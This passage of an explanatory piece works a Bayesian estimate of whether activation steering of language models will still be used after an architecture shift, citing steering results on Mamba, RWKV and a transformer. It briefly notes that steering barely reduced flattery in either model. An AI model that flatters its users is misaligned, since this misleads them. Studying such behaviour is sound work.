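2. **Weigh the new evidence.** Steering worked on Mamba and RWKV. Say this result had a 90% chance of occurring if steering will survive the next shift and 45% if it won't. The second number is high because both models are still neural networks trained to predict text, so success on them was fairly likely anyway. The evidence favours survival by 90/45 = 2.
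3. **Update the odds.** Multiplying 3 to 7 by 2 gives 6 to 7, which is a probability of 6/13, or 46%.
4. **Allow for the possibility of no shift.** Say there is a 50% chance of a shift within the period we care about, and a 90% chance that people still use steering if none occurs. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 68%.

The starting rate affects the result most. If we start with all seventeen older techniques, of which ten survived, the odds after step 3 are 20 to 7, or 74% instead of 46%. That 28-point difference is larger than the 16 points the experiment added. Even within the smaller group, the starting rate of three out of ten has a Wilson interval of 11% to 60%, which becomes 19% to 75% after the update. Someone who thinks the next kind of AI will have nothing like a neural network's internal activity should also give the evidence in step 2 less weight.

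The estimate covers whether people will use steering, not how well it will work. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in the smaller recurrent model and 20 in a transformer of similar size. It had very little effect on flattery in either model.
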